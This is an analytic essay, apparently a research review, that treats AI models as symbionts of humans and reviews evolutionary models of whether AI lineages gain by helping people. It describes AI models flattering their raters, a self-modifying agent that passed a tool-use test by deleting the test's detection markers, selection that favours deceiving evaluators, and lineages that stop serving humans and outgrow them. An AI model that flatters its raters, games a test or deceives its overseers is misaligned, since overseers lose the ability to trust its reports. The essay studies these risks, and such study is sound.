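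If the host is humanity as a whole, the terms "vertical" and "horizontal" don't apply, because humanity has no offspring and there is no unrelated host for an AI to pass to. One can still ask whether AI systems would go on being copied if humanity did badly, and that may be the most important question about persistence.

The choice of host also affects what counts as harm. An app that keeps someone scrolling until three in the morning may harm the user and benefit the firm, so it would be a parasite if the host is the user but a mutualist if the host is the firm. If the host is another model, a disposition could benefit that model, in the sense that developers train many successors from it, without making any human better off.

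### One case, several answers

In the most ordinary case, a developer trains model 2 on answers from model 1, and model 2 picks up model 1's tendency to flatter people.

If the host is the model and the symbiont is the habit, this is vertical transmission. Model 2 is model 1's offspring, and the habit has passed from one to the other much as *Buchnera* passes from an aphid to her young. By the simple argument, the habit should tend to help its host, which here means only that it should tend to help models get successors. It might do so because human raters give flattering answers higher marks.

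If the host is the firm, the habit hasn't been transmitted to a new host, because the same firm had it in the old product and has it in the new one. The nearest biological equivalent is change inside one host, as when some *Wolbachia* variants multiply within a single fly and shorten its life. A habit could likewise outcompete others inside a firm, perhaps by raising one team's usage figures, and later damage the firm.

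If users are the hosts, transmission is horizontal. When model 2 replaces model 1, millions of existing users remain exposed to the habit, and new customers encounter it for the first time. The new customers needn't be related to the old ones, and no user passes the habit to another. They all get it from one central source, as young squid get their bacteria from seawater, except that a company controls the source. Transmission is still horizontal when a mother and her daughter both use the product, because the daughter would have got the same model even if her mother had never used it.

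The family can be the host in a vertical transmission only if the AI reaches the daughter through her mother. Rainey imagines this happening through parents' devices, which would supply the algorithms for their children's devices.

The results also depend on which part of the system is treated as the symbiont. If it is the weight file, and model 2 started from random weights, model 1's weight file has not been transmitted to anything. If it is the whole lineage, the symbiont grows when model 2 is trained, whoever the host is.

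Transmission is vertical when a symbiont passes from a host to that host's offspring. Descent between symbionts doesn't make transmission vertical, because symbionts always descend from other symbionts. Every cold virus comes from an earlier cold virus, for example, but colds spread horizontally. Training a successor from an earlier model is therefore not vertical transmission through humans.

### Coupling

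Three questions are therefore worth putting to any route by which AI spreads:

1. Who is the host?
2. Does the new host descend from the old one?
3. Do copies of the AI become fewer when that host is harmed?

The second question determines whether transmission is labeled vertical or horizontal. The third is about coupling, which is how much an AI's continued copying rises and falls with the success of a named host. Copying here includes keeping a model running and training successors that share its dispositions.

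In biology the label is a fair guide to coupling, and the count of new infections, W = v·w + h, shows why. If the host's reproduction w falls by 1%, and v and h stay the same, then W falls by

v·w / (v·w + h) percent.

For a symbiont that spreads only by inheritance, h is zero and the answer is 1%. For the mild strain in the earlier example, with a v·w of 1.90 and an h of 0.1, it is 0.95%. For the harsh strain, with a v·w of 1.14 and an h of 1.2, it is about 0.49%. A symbiont that relies more on contagion therefore loses less when its host does badly.

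But this assumes that h doesn't depend on how the host is doing. If a symbiont can spread to unrelated hosts only while its own host is healthy and active, h falls with w, and a purely horizontal symbiont can be as strongly coupled to its host as an inherited one.

With AI, the route of transmission could easily be separate from coupling, the degree to which a system's spread depends on how well its host does. Schools might adopt a tutoring program because of other schools' exam results and drop it when their own got worse. The program would spread horizontally, between unrelated schools, but its spread would be closely coupled to their results. A family assistant that holds forty years of photographs and tax records could spread vertically with weak coupling, if the children take it over because moving the records is a nuisance, whether or not it gave their parents good advice. Coupling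 can even be negative. If a companion chatbot makes its users lonelier and lonely people use it more, harming the host increases its use.

So we can't answer the third question for AI from the label. We need to know who decides whether to copy the system, what that person or firm can see, and whether harm to the host would change the decision.

The host's "success" also has to be defined. A chatbot's own success may depend heavily on whether its users keep paying and hardly at all on their health. Timing matters too, because if a harm takes ten years to appear and developers choose new models every few months, they will have chosen many times before anyone notices it.

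Coupling alone is also not enough to favour helpful AI. Every model is coupled to humanity's ability to run power stations, since all of them would stop if the electricity supply failed everywhere. But a model gains no advantage over its rivals by helping to keep the stations running, because they use the same electricity. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* makes the general point that a lineage can rely on human resources and still gain no competitive edge by contributing to human welfare, since lineages that contribute nothing share the benefit. Selection favours the helpful lineage only if harming a host reduces the harmful lineage's copies more than it reduces those of other lineages.

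### Does any of this count as evolution?

An obvious objection to the comparison is that AI systems are designed, so it makes little difference how they spread. Bacteria evolve because their offspring vary and some do better than others, whereas a company copies a weight file exactly, and the model behaves as it does because engineers trained it towards a target.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares a deployed language model to a moth with deceptive markings. How common the moth's genes become depends on whether the deception works, but according to Boudry, nothing about the model's future propagation depends on whether it deceives anybody. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

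Boudry accepts that AI undergoes a kind of selection, but compares it to dog breeding. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry takes up this distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and thinks that today's AI belongs entirely to the breeder scenario. *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry wrote with Simon Friederich, agrees that AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

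The point about exact copying is the weakest part of the objection, because selection doesn't need errors at every copy. Training and fine-tuning supply the variation, and copying the result exactly a million times means only that inheritance between those steps is perfect.

The point about training is better, and the most useful reply to it comes from Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. Dalla Riva treats a training run as development, the equivalent of an embryo growing into an animal. Nobody expects natural selection to explain how one embryo grows. The things that evolve, on this account, are whole trained models and their lineages, which companies copy, modify, distil into successors or abandon. Such a population is Darwinian if it meets four conditions:

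- New models inherit a good deal from older ones, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data.
- Lineages differ because of changes in what they inherit.
- The better a lineage is expected to do in deployment, the likelier people are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
- Success depends on the performance of the whole model over the relevant range of tasks.

Dalla Riva tested the idea with very small language models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Each model had a recipe that set how much of the code in its training data kept its brackets. Dalla Riva scored each model on whether it predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with the brackets shuffled. Models scored about zero (−0.002) when none of their training code kept its brackets, 0.46 when a tenth did, and 0.78 when all of it did. Dalla Riva then let a population of models reproduce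 according to their scores. Over 25 generations, the average share of bracketed code in the recipes rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Selection among the models changed the recipes even though each model learned by ordinary training.

The first two conditions clearly hold in the AI industry. The third holds more loosely, since a company may drop a popular model to save money, or build on an unpopular one because its engineers know it well. But success almost certainly makes some difference, and here Boudry's claim about deception seems too strong. A model's weights don't change when it fools a user, but a model that fools the people who rate its answers looks better than its rivals, so its developer is more likely to base the next model on it.

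Dalla Riva needs stronger assumptions to predict where such a population will end up. For instance, a lineage's success must not depend on its competitors, the tasks must stay much the same, and parents must be chosen in proportion to their success. These assumptions fail seriously when success depends strongly on the competition, when tasks change rapidly, or when engineers change the objective itself. All of these are familiar in commercial AI, and Dalla Riva says the assumptions are more plausible for the tiny laboratory models. So there is enough heredity, variation and selection for the argument about symbionts to apply, but not enough to calculate the outcome from an equation.

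Domestication doesn't make the selection harmless. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that humans can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years.

### When change is directed

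Dalla Riva calls the changes that engineers make to models "Lamarckian", after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Engineers see a failure, design an improvement and build it into the next model. This is a bigger problem for the transmission argument than exact copying, because engineers can make the improvement without waiting for one lineage to outgrow another.

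*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which everyone chooses between two actions. Only one action pays off in each generation, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches that action's probability of success. The first action's probability of success then rises from 40% to 60%. At that point, one individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that chooses the first action 60% of the time, while everyone else still chooses it 40% of the time.

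The population can adapt in three ways. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, and the rare lineage has to grow until it takes over. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, they first try a variant of themselves, which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, then learn from there. They can also try several variants and keep the one that an evaluator rates best.

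Lo and Zhao measured how long a population took to recover 99% of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour. It took about 145 generations on average by selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and 6.2 with a single self-generated variant per generation. If each major model is a generation and a developer releases two a year, selection alone would take about seven decades, and adding the self-generated variant would cut that to about three years. In this example, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation.

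As the other lineages learn, they become more like the well-adapted one, and its advantage shrinks. Selection continues, but the differences between strains that it acts on get smaller, and the transmission argument depends on those differences lasting. If a developer can give every model it makes the same new disposition in one training run, the disposition can spread without one strain outcompeting the others. We can then predict much less about what the AI will be like from its transmission route, and more from the developer's target.

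Hosts could benefit because developers can correct a model's harmful traits, which an aphid can't do with its bacteria. A developer who notices that a model harms people can train the harm out of the next one, even if the harmful version was spreading well.

The evaluator's target may be wrong. In another version of the model, where the target differs from the behaviour that succeeds, the learners approach the wrong target just as fast as they would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the mistake if some lineage already has the right behaviour, because that lineage grows faster, but this may take a very long time. If the evaluator aims at 55% when the right answer is 60%, Lo and Zhao's formula gives the correct lineage an advantage of about half a percent per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, that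 lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and later generations inherit the successful changes. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test used to detect it.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, finds a similar danger by another method. In the model, AIs design their own descendants and humans allocate resources among them. Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible designs, and shows that success need not increase over time without further assumptions. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real ability contributes, evolution favours both ability and deception. *Simulating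 the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* reports simulations in which no single safeguard kept deceptive beliefs from taking over without greatly reducing performance. Combining better evaluators with tests that adapted over time worked much better.

When change is directed, coupling depends on the people or systems that set the target. A developer that looks only at ratings will train towards high ratings, and harm to users will alter the next model only if it affects those ratings. If users of a chatbot slowly got worse at their jobs but rated it as highly as ever, the developer would see no reason in its data to change its training.

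Selection still matters for dispositions that nobody is trying to shape. If no one has noticed that a model gives slightly worse medical advice late in long conversations, no one is training that tendency in or out. Whether it becomes more common depends on who copies the models that have it, and why.

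## When an AI lineage gains by benefiting humans

The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the earth and would treat people kindly. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines would look after us much as we look after horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, help produce their young and set them right "when they are sick". Butler added that this complete dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought a remote prospect. The argument doesn't seem to have reassured him, because he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

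People depend on hens for eggs, yet many hens spend their lives in cages, so dependence doesn't guarantee kindness. Butler's argument runs together three claims that need separating:

- An AI depends on humans if people would stop copying it, and nothing else would copy it, once they withdrew their support.
- An AI benefits humans if they are better off because of what it does.
- An AI lineage gains by benefiting humans if doing so makes its copies more common relative to those of other lineages.

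Selection favours helpful lineages only if they gain by helping. They may not gain, even if they depend on humans and do them a great deal of good.

Suppose two AI lineages start out equally common. One spends 5% of its resources on medical research, which keeps more people healthy and at work building data centres. The added computing power lets both lineages grow by an extra 10% each round, but the cost of the research reduces the helpful lineage's gain to 4.5%. After 50 rounds, the helpful lineage makes up about 7% of the total. Both lineages depend on humans, and both have more copies than they would have had without the research, but the helpful lineage's share keeps shrinking towards zero.

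Plants have the same problem with the many strains of microbes that share their roots. Denison and Muller (2022) argue in *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* that a mutualism with several strains per plant can last only if the plant penalises the less helpful strains.

### A model of shocks and repairs

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT look for conditions under which a helpful AI lineage would outgrow its competitors. They also built the model comparing selection with learning.

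The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing that is enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. Time runs in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting about three months to a year. In each cycle, an instance either provides a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned action, or puts all its resources into replicating itself, which they call the self-directed action. The service uses a fraction c of the resources that would otherwise go to new instances. Lineages differ in f, the share of their instances that take the aligned action.

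In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m instances for the next cycle, while an aligned one leaves m(1 − c) because helping humans reduces the number by a fraction c. But with probability p, a shock hits every instance at once, such as a failure of the shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. An instance then leaves copies only if someone or something restores it.

Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 0.5, they restore both kinds equally often, and if s is 1, they restore only the aligned ones, which helped them. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1, which rises from 0 to 1 as s rises from 0.5 to 1. An instance that humans restore gets hH copies in the next cycle. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, which gives every instance hA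 copies whatever humans do.

This is close to Butler's picture of people setting sick machines right, except that people now choose which machines to repair.

### How much help selection favours

A lineage's size multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a lineage that falls to a tenth of its size has to grow tenfold to recover. The winner in the long run is therefore the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

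p·log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p)·log[m(1 − f·c)]

The first bracket is the average number of copies per instance after a shock, and the second is the number after a normal cycle. Raising f increases the first and reduces the second. Growth is highest where a little more help would cost as much in normal cycles as it saved in shocks. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for f gives

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

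If the formula gives a value below 0, selection favours no help, and if the value is above 1, selection favours help from every instance. The formula applies when s is above 0.5. At s = 0.5, helping earns nothing extra and f* is zero.

Lo and Zhao call the term p/c the hedge because helping works like insurance, and is worth more when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. They call the next term leakage because some restoration reaches instances that did not help, which makes helping less worthwhile. They call the last term substitution, since a lineage that can restore itself needs human repairs less.

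If shocks occur in 2% of cycles, the cost is 5% and targeting accuracy is 0.9, then r is 0.8. The hedge is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and the leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12. For a lineage that cannot restore itself, f* is about 0.28. The table compares three lineages over 50 cycles that include one shock, assuming that each restored instance leaves one copy.

| Share of instances that help | Copies per instance after a shock | Growth in a normal cycle, relative to no help | Size after 50 cycles, relative to no help |
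|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 28% | 0.32 | 0.986 | 1.62 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.73 |

The fully helpful lineage keeps nine times as large a share of itself through the shock as the lineage that never helps, but it grows so much less over the 49 normal cycles that it ends up smaller. The mixed lineage gives up only 1.4% of its growth in each normal cycle and more than triples the share that survives the shock.

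Now let the lineage restore itself a fifth as well as humans can, so that hA/hH is 0.2. Substitution takes away about another 0.25, and the favoured share drops to about 0.03. Help disappears altogether when hA/hH reaches

r·p/((1 − p)c) − (1 − s)

which is about 0.23 here. Even perfect targeting would raise this limit only to about 0.41. So a lineage can still get most of its repairs from humans and have no reason to help them.

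Accuracy has a threshold too. Selection favours some help only if s is greater than

[(1 − p)c(1 + hA/hH) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

In this example, the threshold is about 0.78 with no self-restoration. People who restored helpful instances three times out of four and other instances one time out of four would get no help in the long run. If shocks came in only one cycle in a thousand, the threshold would rise to about 0.98.

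### Rewards in ordinary times

People can also support helpful AI when nothing has gone wrong, by paying for it or giving it more computing power. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans can give a reward in normal cycles with the same accuracy as restoration. The reward is worth a fraction B of an instance's normal yield. If r·B is at least c and s is above 0.5, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps.

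The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology. Under that rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if relatedness (r) times the benefit to the relative exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness measures how much of the benefit reaches other carriers of the gene. For an AI lineage, r measures how much more of the reward reaches instances that help than instances that don't.

Fairly small rewards are enough. In the example, the reward B has to be 6.25%, and even 3% raises the favoured share from 0.28 to about 0.65. Rewards work better than repairs because they arrive in nearly every cycle rather than in one in fifty, as repairs do. They also keep their effect when a lineage can recover from shocks by itself, provided that what humans offer still adds the same fraction to its yield.

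Ordinary commerce therefore looks more promising than emergency repairs. But a subscription is a well-targeted reward only if people pay more for AI that benefits them than for AI that doesn't. If s were 0.6, the reward would have to reach 25% of an instance's yield to favour full alignment.

### Needing humans less

Selection can change how much a lineage depends on human repairs. Lo and Zhao consider a lineage that can put resources either into serving humans or into its own ability to recover, for instance by keeping spare machines. In the example, diverting 1% of its yield to services gains the lineage 0.16 extra copies per instance after a shock, if each restored instance leaves one copy. If putting the same 1% into self-repair adds more than 0.16 copies, selection favours providing no services at all. A slight improvement in repair technology can therefore cause a lineage to stop serving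 humans entirely.

Help can also disappear without any new technology. Suppose human repair crews can do only a fixed amount of work after each shock. As the AI population grows, each instance gets less of that work, so hH falls and hA/hH rises. If the ratio starts at 0.1, the favoured share in the example is about 0.16. Doubling the number of instances reduces that share to 0.03, and a little more growth reduces it to zero.

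After AI systems stop helping humans, the help can return if their population needs human repairs to grow. Such a population can't grow without limit, and in one simulation shocks repeatedly made it small enough to gain from helping again. If the population can grow without human repairs, it eventually stays too large to gain from helping, and the help ends for good.

### How accurately people can target

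An accuracy of 0.9 is hard to reach because people have to judge correctly and then give or withhold support accordingly. Suppose they misjudge one instance in ten and act on their judgement nine times out of ten. Then s is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the favoured share falls from 0.28 to about 0.12.

People may also reward AI systems for something other than benefiting them. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 after users protested at its removal, but users may miss a model for reasons other than the good it does them. If a lineage can earn support by seeming helpful, selection will favour seeming helpful. Harris reaches the same conclusion with a model of self-designing AIs, and suggests tying reproduction to a well-defined computational task rather than to human judgement. That could make deception less rewarding, but the task would still have to match what people need. Harris also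 shows that if an AI's value to humans is only correlated with its reproductive success, and has no lower limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even when the AIs become as successful as possible.

Pea plants have directed support to their more helpful bacteria for millions of years, but they still do it imperfectly. The bacteria live in small lumps on the plants' roots, called nodules, and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (2026), Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues gave peas pairs of strains drawn from three: one that supplied nitrogen at the normal rate, one that supplied it at about 30% of that rate, and one that supplied none. The plants penalised nodules containing the 30% strain when the normal strain was also present, but not when it was paired with the strain that supplied none. After 28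 days, the penalised nodules held fewer of the cells that convert nitrogen, and their other bacteria were smaller, a sign of starvation.

Underwood and colleagues found that when a good strain and a useless one shared a nodule, the plant responded to the nodule's total output and penalised both strains alike. This limits what a useless strain can gain by sharing a nodule with a good one, but it also harms the good one. People who pay for an AI model similarly reward or drop the whole product, including its useful skills and its harmful behaviours.

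Comparison also works poorly when most partners are bad. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* reports that peas penalise a less effective strain less severely when it occupies more of the nodules, so a strain in the majority may escape the penalty. If every chatbot on the market flattered its users, people who compared chatbots would have little reason to penalise any one of them for it.

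### Who pays for targeting

Finding out whether an AI benefits people takes time and money, but people who make no effort to find out also benefit from better AI. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people. Some spend time and money to target their support at helpful AI, and the others support AI at random. If everybody benefits equally from helpful AI, those who target do worse than those who don't, and targeting dies out. The favoured share of helpful AI then falls to zero.

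Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already target. Suppose in the running example that people who target are 90% accurate and everyone else is 50% accurate. About 69% of people must then target before selection favours any help from AI. Below that level, targeting brings no return and declines further. Once enough people target, AI helps more, targeting becomes more worthwhile, and the habit can spread to everyone.

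In the model, targeting is a heritable trait that spreads through differences in human population growth, which would take many generations. Real people copy each other's habits and set up institutions much faster. A tax-funded testing agency could spread the cost over everyone who benefits. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance, and someone would still have to persuade taxpayers to fund the agency.

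### Whether some help is enough

Selection may favour some help from AI but too little to keep humans going. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

G + E·[f·b − (1 − f)·d]

where G is growth without AI, b the benefit from aligned activity, d the damage from self-directed activity, and E humans' exposure to AI, which rises with the number of instances per person. As AI becomes very abundant, and if exposure has no upper limit, humans keep growing only when f is greater than d/(b + d). If exposure levels off at a maximum, the required share is lower, because G can make up for some of the damage.

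If help and harm are equally strong, half of all instances have to help. Repairs alone could not achieve that in the running example, because f* can never exceed p/c, which is 0.4. If helping does three times as much good as self-direction does harm, the required share is 0.25, and the 0.28 favoured by selection is enough. But the favoured share would fall below 0.25 if the lineage could restore itself just over 2% as well as humans can. When the favoured share is too low and AI can outgrow humans without human repairs, the human population in the model falls towards zero, even though some instances help.

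To see how restrictive the share requirement is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of the parameters from ranges they chose for illustration. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% of normal yield raised this to 36.4%. Even without rewards, it rose to 99.7% when shocks were more common, targeting was more accurate, help took fewer resources and the required share was lower, all at once. These figures suggest that the result depends on several conditions holding together and that rewards in ordinary times make a large difference, but they are not odds for the real world.

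### The protection that dependence gives

Butler's argument is stronger on the narrower question of whether machines could wipe us out. Suppose AI lineages cannot restore themselves, and humans' capacity to repair them shrinks towards nothing as the human population falls. If AI activity harms people and reduces their numbers, they can repair less, so each shock destroys more of the AI population, and the fewer remaining instances do less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions, and with limited exposure to AI, the human population cannot shrink to nothing.

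In a simulation of this case, 20% of instances helped humans, but humans needed 32% to help. The AI population grew while humans declined, then collapsed because too few humans were left to repair it. Humans recovered, and the AI population began to grow again. The favoured share stayed at 20% throughout because, without self-restoration, it doesn't depend on the number of humans. The AI's dependence on humans limited the damage here but didn't make the AI more helpful. A human population going through such a cycle could lose many people before it recovered.

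This protection can fail when the AI can partly restore itself. A growing human population can repair more, which raises the share of instances that help, and a shrinking one does the reverse. The outcome can then depend on luck. Two simulated histories had the same starting point. In one, five shocks during the first human generation held the AI population back long enough for human growth to make helping worthwhile, and humans prospered. In the other, there was only one shock, AI became abundant too soon, and humans declined. Help reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random histories.

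### A model with mutual benefit built in

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) starts with humans and AI benefiting each other and asks whether this will last. The model describes the physical, psychological and social condition of humans and AI systems. Humans supply things like data, energy and maintenance, and AI supplies things like prediction and physical work. The condition of both improves when supply better matches demand. Chakraborty calls the desired arrangement "conditional mutualism under governance".

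The system has a single stable equilibrium if restraining forces, including governance, outweigh the mutual coupling between humans and AI. Stronger coupling can raise the level at which both settle, but it also makes this condition harder to meet. In simulations from a grid of starting points, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7.0% in a state where neither side benefited much. Most of the bad outcomes came from starting with highly developed AI. The coexistence index was 0.991 with normal governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much.

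These results don't show whether an AI lineage gains by helping humans, because the model has no competing lineages. AI benefits humans in the model because the equations couple the two. The general version is also built so that the whole system moves in whatever direction most increases a combined score for safety, mutual usefulness and similar qualities. A lineage that did better by using up its hosts would pull the system the other way, but the equations don't include one. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency rather than measurements of real societies. They might describe how a mutualism behaves once something else has prevented cheating, and Lo and Zhao's model addresses what could prevent it.

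### What the formula assumes

The formula for f* assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, so that 28% of them can help while the rest do not. Real copies of a model share their weights and tend to behave alike. Lo and Zhao work out the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage act alike in any given cycle. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With shocks in 2% of cycles, a cost of 5%, a targeting accuracy of 0.9 and no self-restoration, selection favours none, as the bottom row of the table suggests, but it would favour full alignment if shocks came in 2.3% of cycles.

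Identical copies could perhaps avoid this all-or-nothing choice if each divided its effort. If every instance spent 28% of its effort on services, at 28% of the cost, and humans repaired it in proportion, the result would be the same as for a mixed lineage. But people would have to reward degrees of helpfulness rather than just sort AI into good and bad.

Nobody knows how often shocks happen. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of an event matching their definition, a failure that eliminates every instance of a model, with none restored afterward. Developers keep stored copies of weights, so an interruption in service need not greatly reduce the number of instances that run later. If real shocks are rare or mild, the hedge is worth little, and whether a lineage gains by benefiting humans depends almost entirely on rewards.

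Selection in the model is also slow. The lineage with 28% helpers gains about 1% per cycle on the lineage with none. If it started at a hundredth of its rival's size, it would need about 475 cycles of average growth to catch up, or more than a century even at four cycles a year. Developers who wanted a more helpful model would train one long before then, so the formula is more useful for showing which direction competition pushes than for forecasting how AI will behave.

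The conclusions about human survival are less well supported than the formula for f*. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms human population growth and that the harm increases as AI becomes more abundant, but they don't derive either assumption from an account of jobs, food or conflict. If self-directed AI did little harm even in large numbers, humans could survive without its help. The formula would still hold, because it doesn't use these assumptions.

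### Targeting compared with inheritance

Biologists distinguish two ways that helping a partner can benefit the helper. One is partner choice, which includes targeting. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* gives the example of fish that let cleaner fish eat their parasites but avoid cleaners that bite healthy flesh. The other is partner fidelity feedback, in which partners stay together long enough that each gains by helping the other. Vertical transmission is an example, because when a strain helps its host have more offspring, those offspring carry the strain.

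Inheritance does this without anybody having to identify the helper, so a strain of bacteria can't prosper merely by looking useful. But inheritance returns the benefit to everything the offspring inherit, whether or not it helped. Denison and Muller point out that when several strains travel in a plant's seeds, all of them benefit from the plant's reproduction, yet each does better if another strain stays behind to protect the leaves. Similarly, if a family handed down five AI assistants and only one had ever given good advice, the other four would benefit equally from the family's success.

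Targeting lets people keep the good assistant and drop the other four. It also works without inheritance, as when the host is humanity as a whole. In that case, helpful lineages can gain only if people direct their support to them, much as hosts do in Shapiro and Turner's partner-choice model.

Targeting is limited because people can reward only what they notice. Suppose an assistant's reminders prevented a few serious accidents over the years. The family wouldn't know about the accidents it had avoided, and might replace the assistant with one that had a nicer voice. Inheritance could still favour the original assistant, since families that avoided the accidents would have more surviving children to leave it to. But a human generation takes 25 to 30 years, during which Lo and Zhao's AI lineages would go through 25 to 120 cycles of training and deployment.

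## AI passed from parents to children or from firm to firm

Very few of the ways people copy AI are vertical in the biologists' strict sense, where the hosts are people and the next hosts are their own children. The most detailed case is still only a proposal. Rainey imagines a law requiring everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy their device's contents onto the one they give each child. The child's device would start with everything the parents' device had learned over years about what they buy, whom they listen to and how they respond to advice.

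Children tend to resemble their parents because they inherit their genes, and under this law a child's AI would also resemble the parents' AI. If some combinations of person and AI left more children than others, those combinations would become more common, and natural selection would act on the pair as a unit. Biologists call it an "evolutionary transition in individuality" when things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce together. Rainey's main precedent is the merger of two ancient microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants.

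Parents have always handed down things such as hammers, and a good hammer can also affect how a family fares. Rainey argues that AI differs because it can learn from people and influence them in return, whereas a hammer hardly responds to its owner. The distinction is reasonable, because a hammer that one family has used for forty years works much like any other, which leaves selection little to act on. An assistant that had adapted to one family for forty years could be quite unlike the neighbours' assistant, depending on how companies build assistants.

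### Reproduction imposed from outside

Phones don't reproduce, so the law has to supply a substitute for reproduction. Rainey calls such outside arrangements ecological scaffolding, meaning conditions that make a group vary, reproduce and pass on its traits even though it can't yet do these things by itself.

Rainey gives the example of bacteria in a pond that get enough oxygen only by growing in mats around reeds at the surface. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge, so each mat can differ from the rest. Eventually a mat becomes too heavy and collapses. Cells from another mat then colonise the bare reed, and the new mat resembles the one they came from. Mats that last longer have more chances to spread. The cells need no special ability to reproduce as a group, because the spacing of the reeds and the movement of cells between them are enough.

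Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea for Rainey's article with two kinds of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looks yellow. They put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells, each a separate community. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, discarded the rest, and took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community to start 60 new ones. In one version they chose the communities closest to yellow, and in the other they chose at random. Both versions ran for 35 rounds, or about ten weeks.

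When the researchers chose communities at random, green cells took over every community because they grew faster than red ones. When the researchers chose by colour, yellow communities persisted. Green cells still had the advantage inside each well, but selection among communities outweighed selection among cells because the researchers kept discarding the wells where green had got furthest ahead.

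The yellow communities still relied on someone to sort them. They couldn't reliably produce yellow offspring, since a sample of 100 cells from an even mixture can easily contain 45 of one colour and 55 of the other by chance. Rainey expects longer selection to favour mutants that keep the mixture even, such as red cells that attach to green ones. In mathematical models, communities evolve ways to correct the mixture and keep them after outside selection stops. The experiment shows that an outside rule can make selection act on a partnership, but it doesn't show that the partnership comes to sustain itself.

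Rainey predicts that people and their devices would go through the second stage too. The AI depends on people from the start, and selection on the pair would make people depend more on the AI, until the two would stay together without a law. If that is right, repealing the law after a few generations might not undo its effects.

### Three routes into human evolution

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, lists the device law as one of three ways AI could become part of human evolution. "Autogenic" means that the new partner comes from within the lineage, as transmissible cancers come from an animal's own cells. AI would be such a partner because humans made it. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper explains how one could recognise such a change but does not predict that any of this will happen.

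On one route, AI systems persist and change but don't reproduce. On another, they reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with humans, much as two free-living microbes might. On a third, which includes the device law, AI becomes an inherited part of how humans develop. Human–AI pairs can reproduce as pairs only on the second and third routes.

Rainey places today's large language models on the route without reproduction, because companies retrain and update them as continuing services. Dalla Riva instead treats a retrained model as a descendant of the old one. Either description suits a company that replaces its only model once a year, but "reproduction" seems the better word when people outside the company turn one published model into hundreds of different versions.

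Persistent AI could still affect human evolution. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg describe a worldwide system that advises people and mediates between them. They call it "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists partner choice, careers and access to education as examples of what AI already influences.

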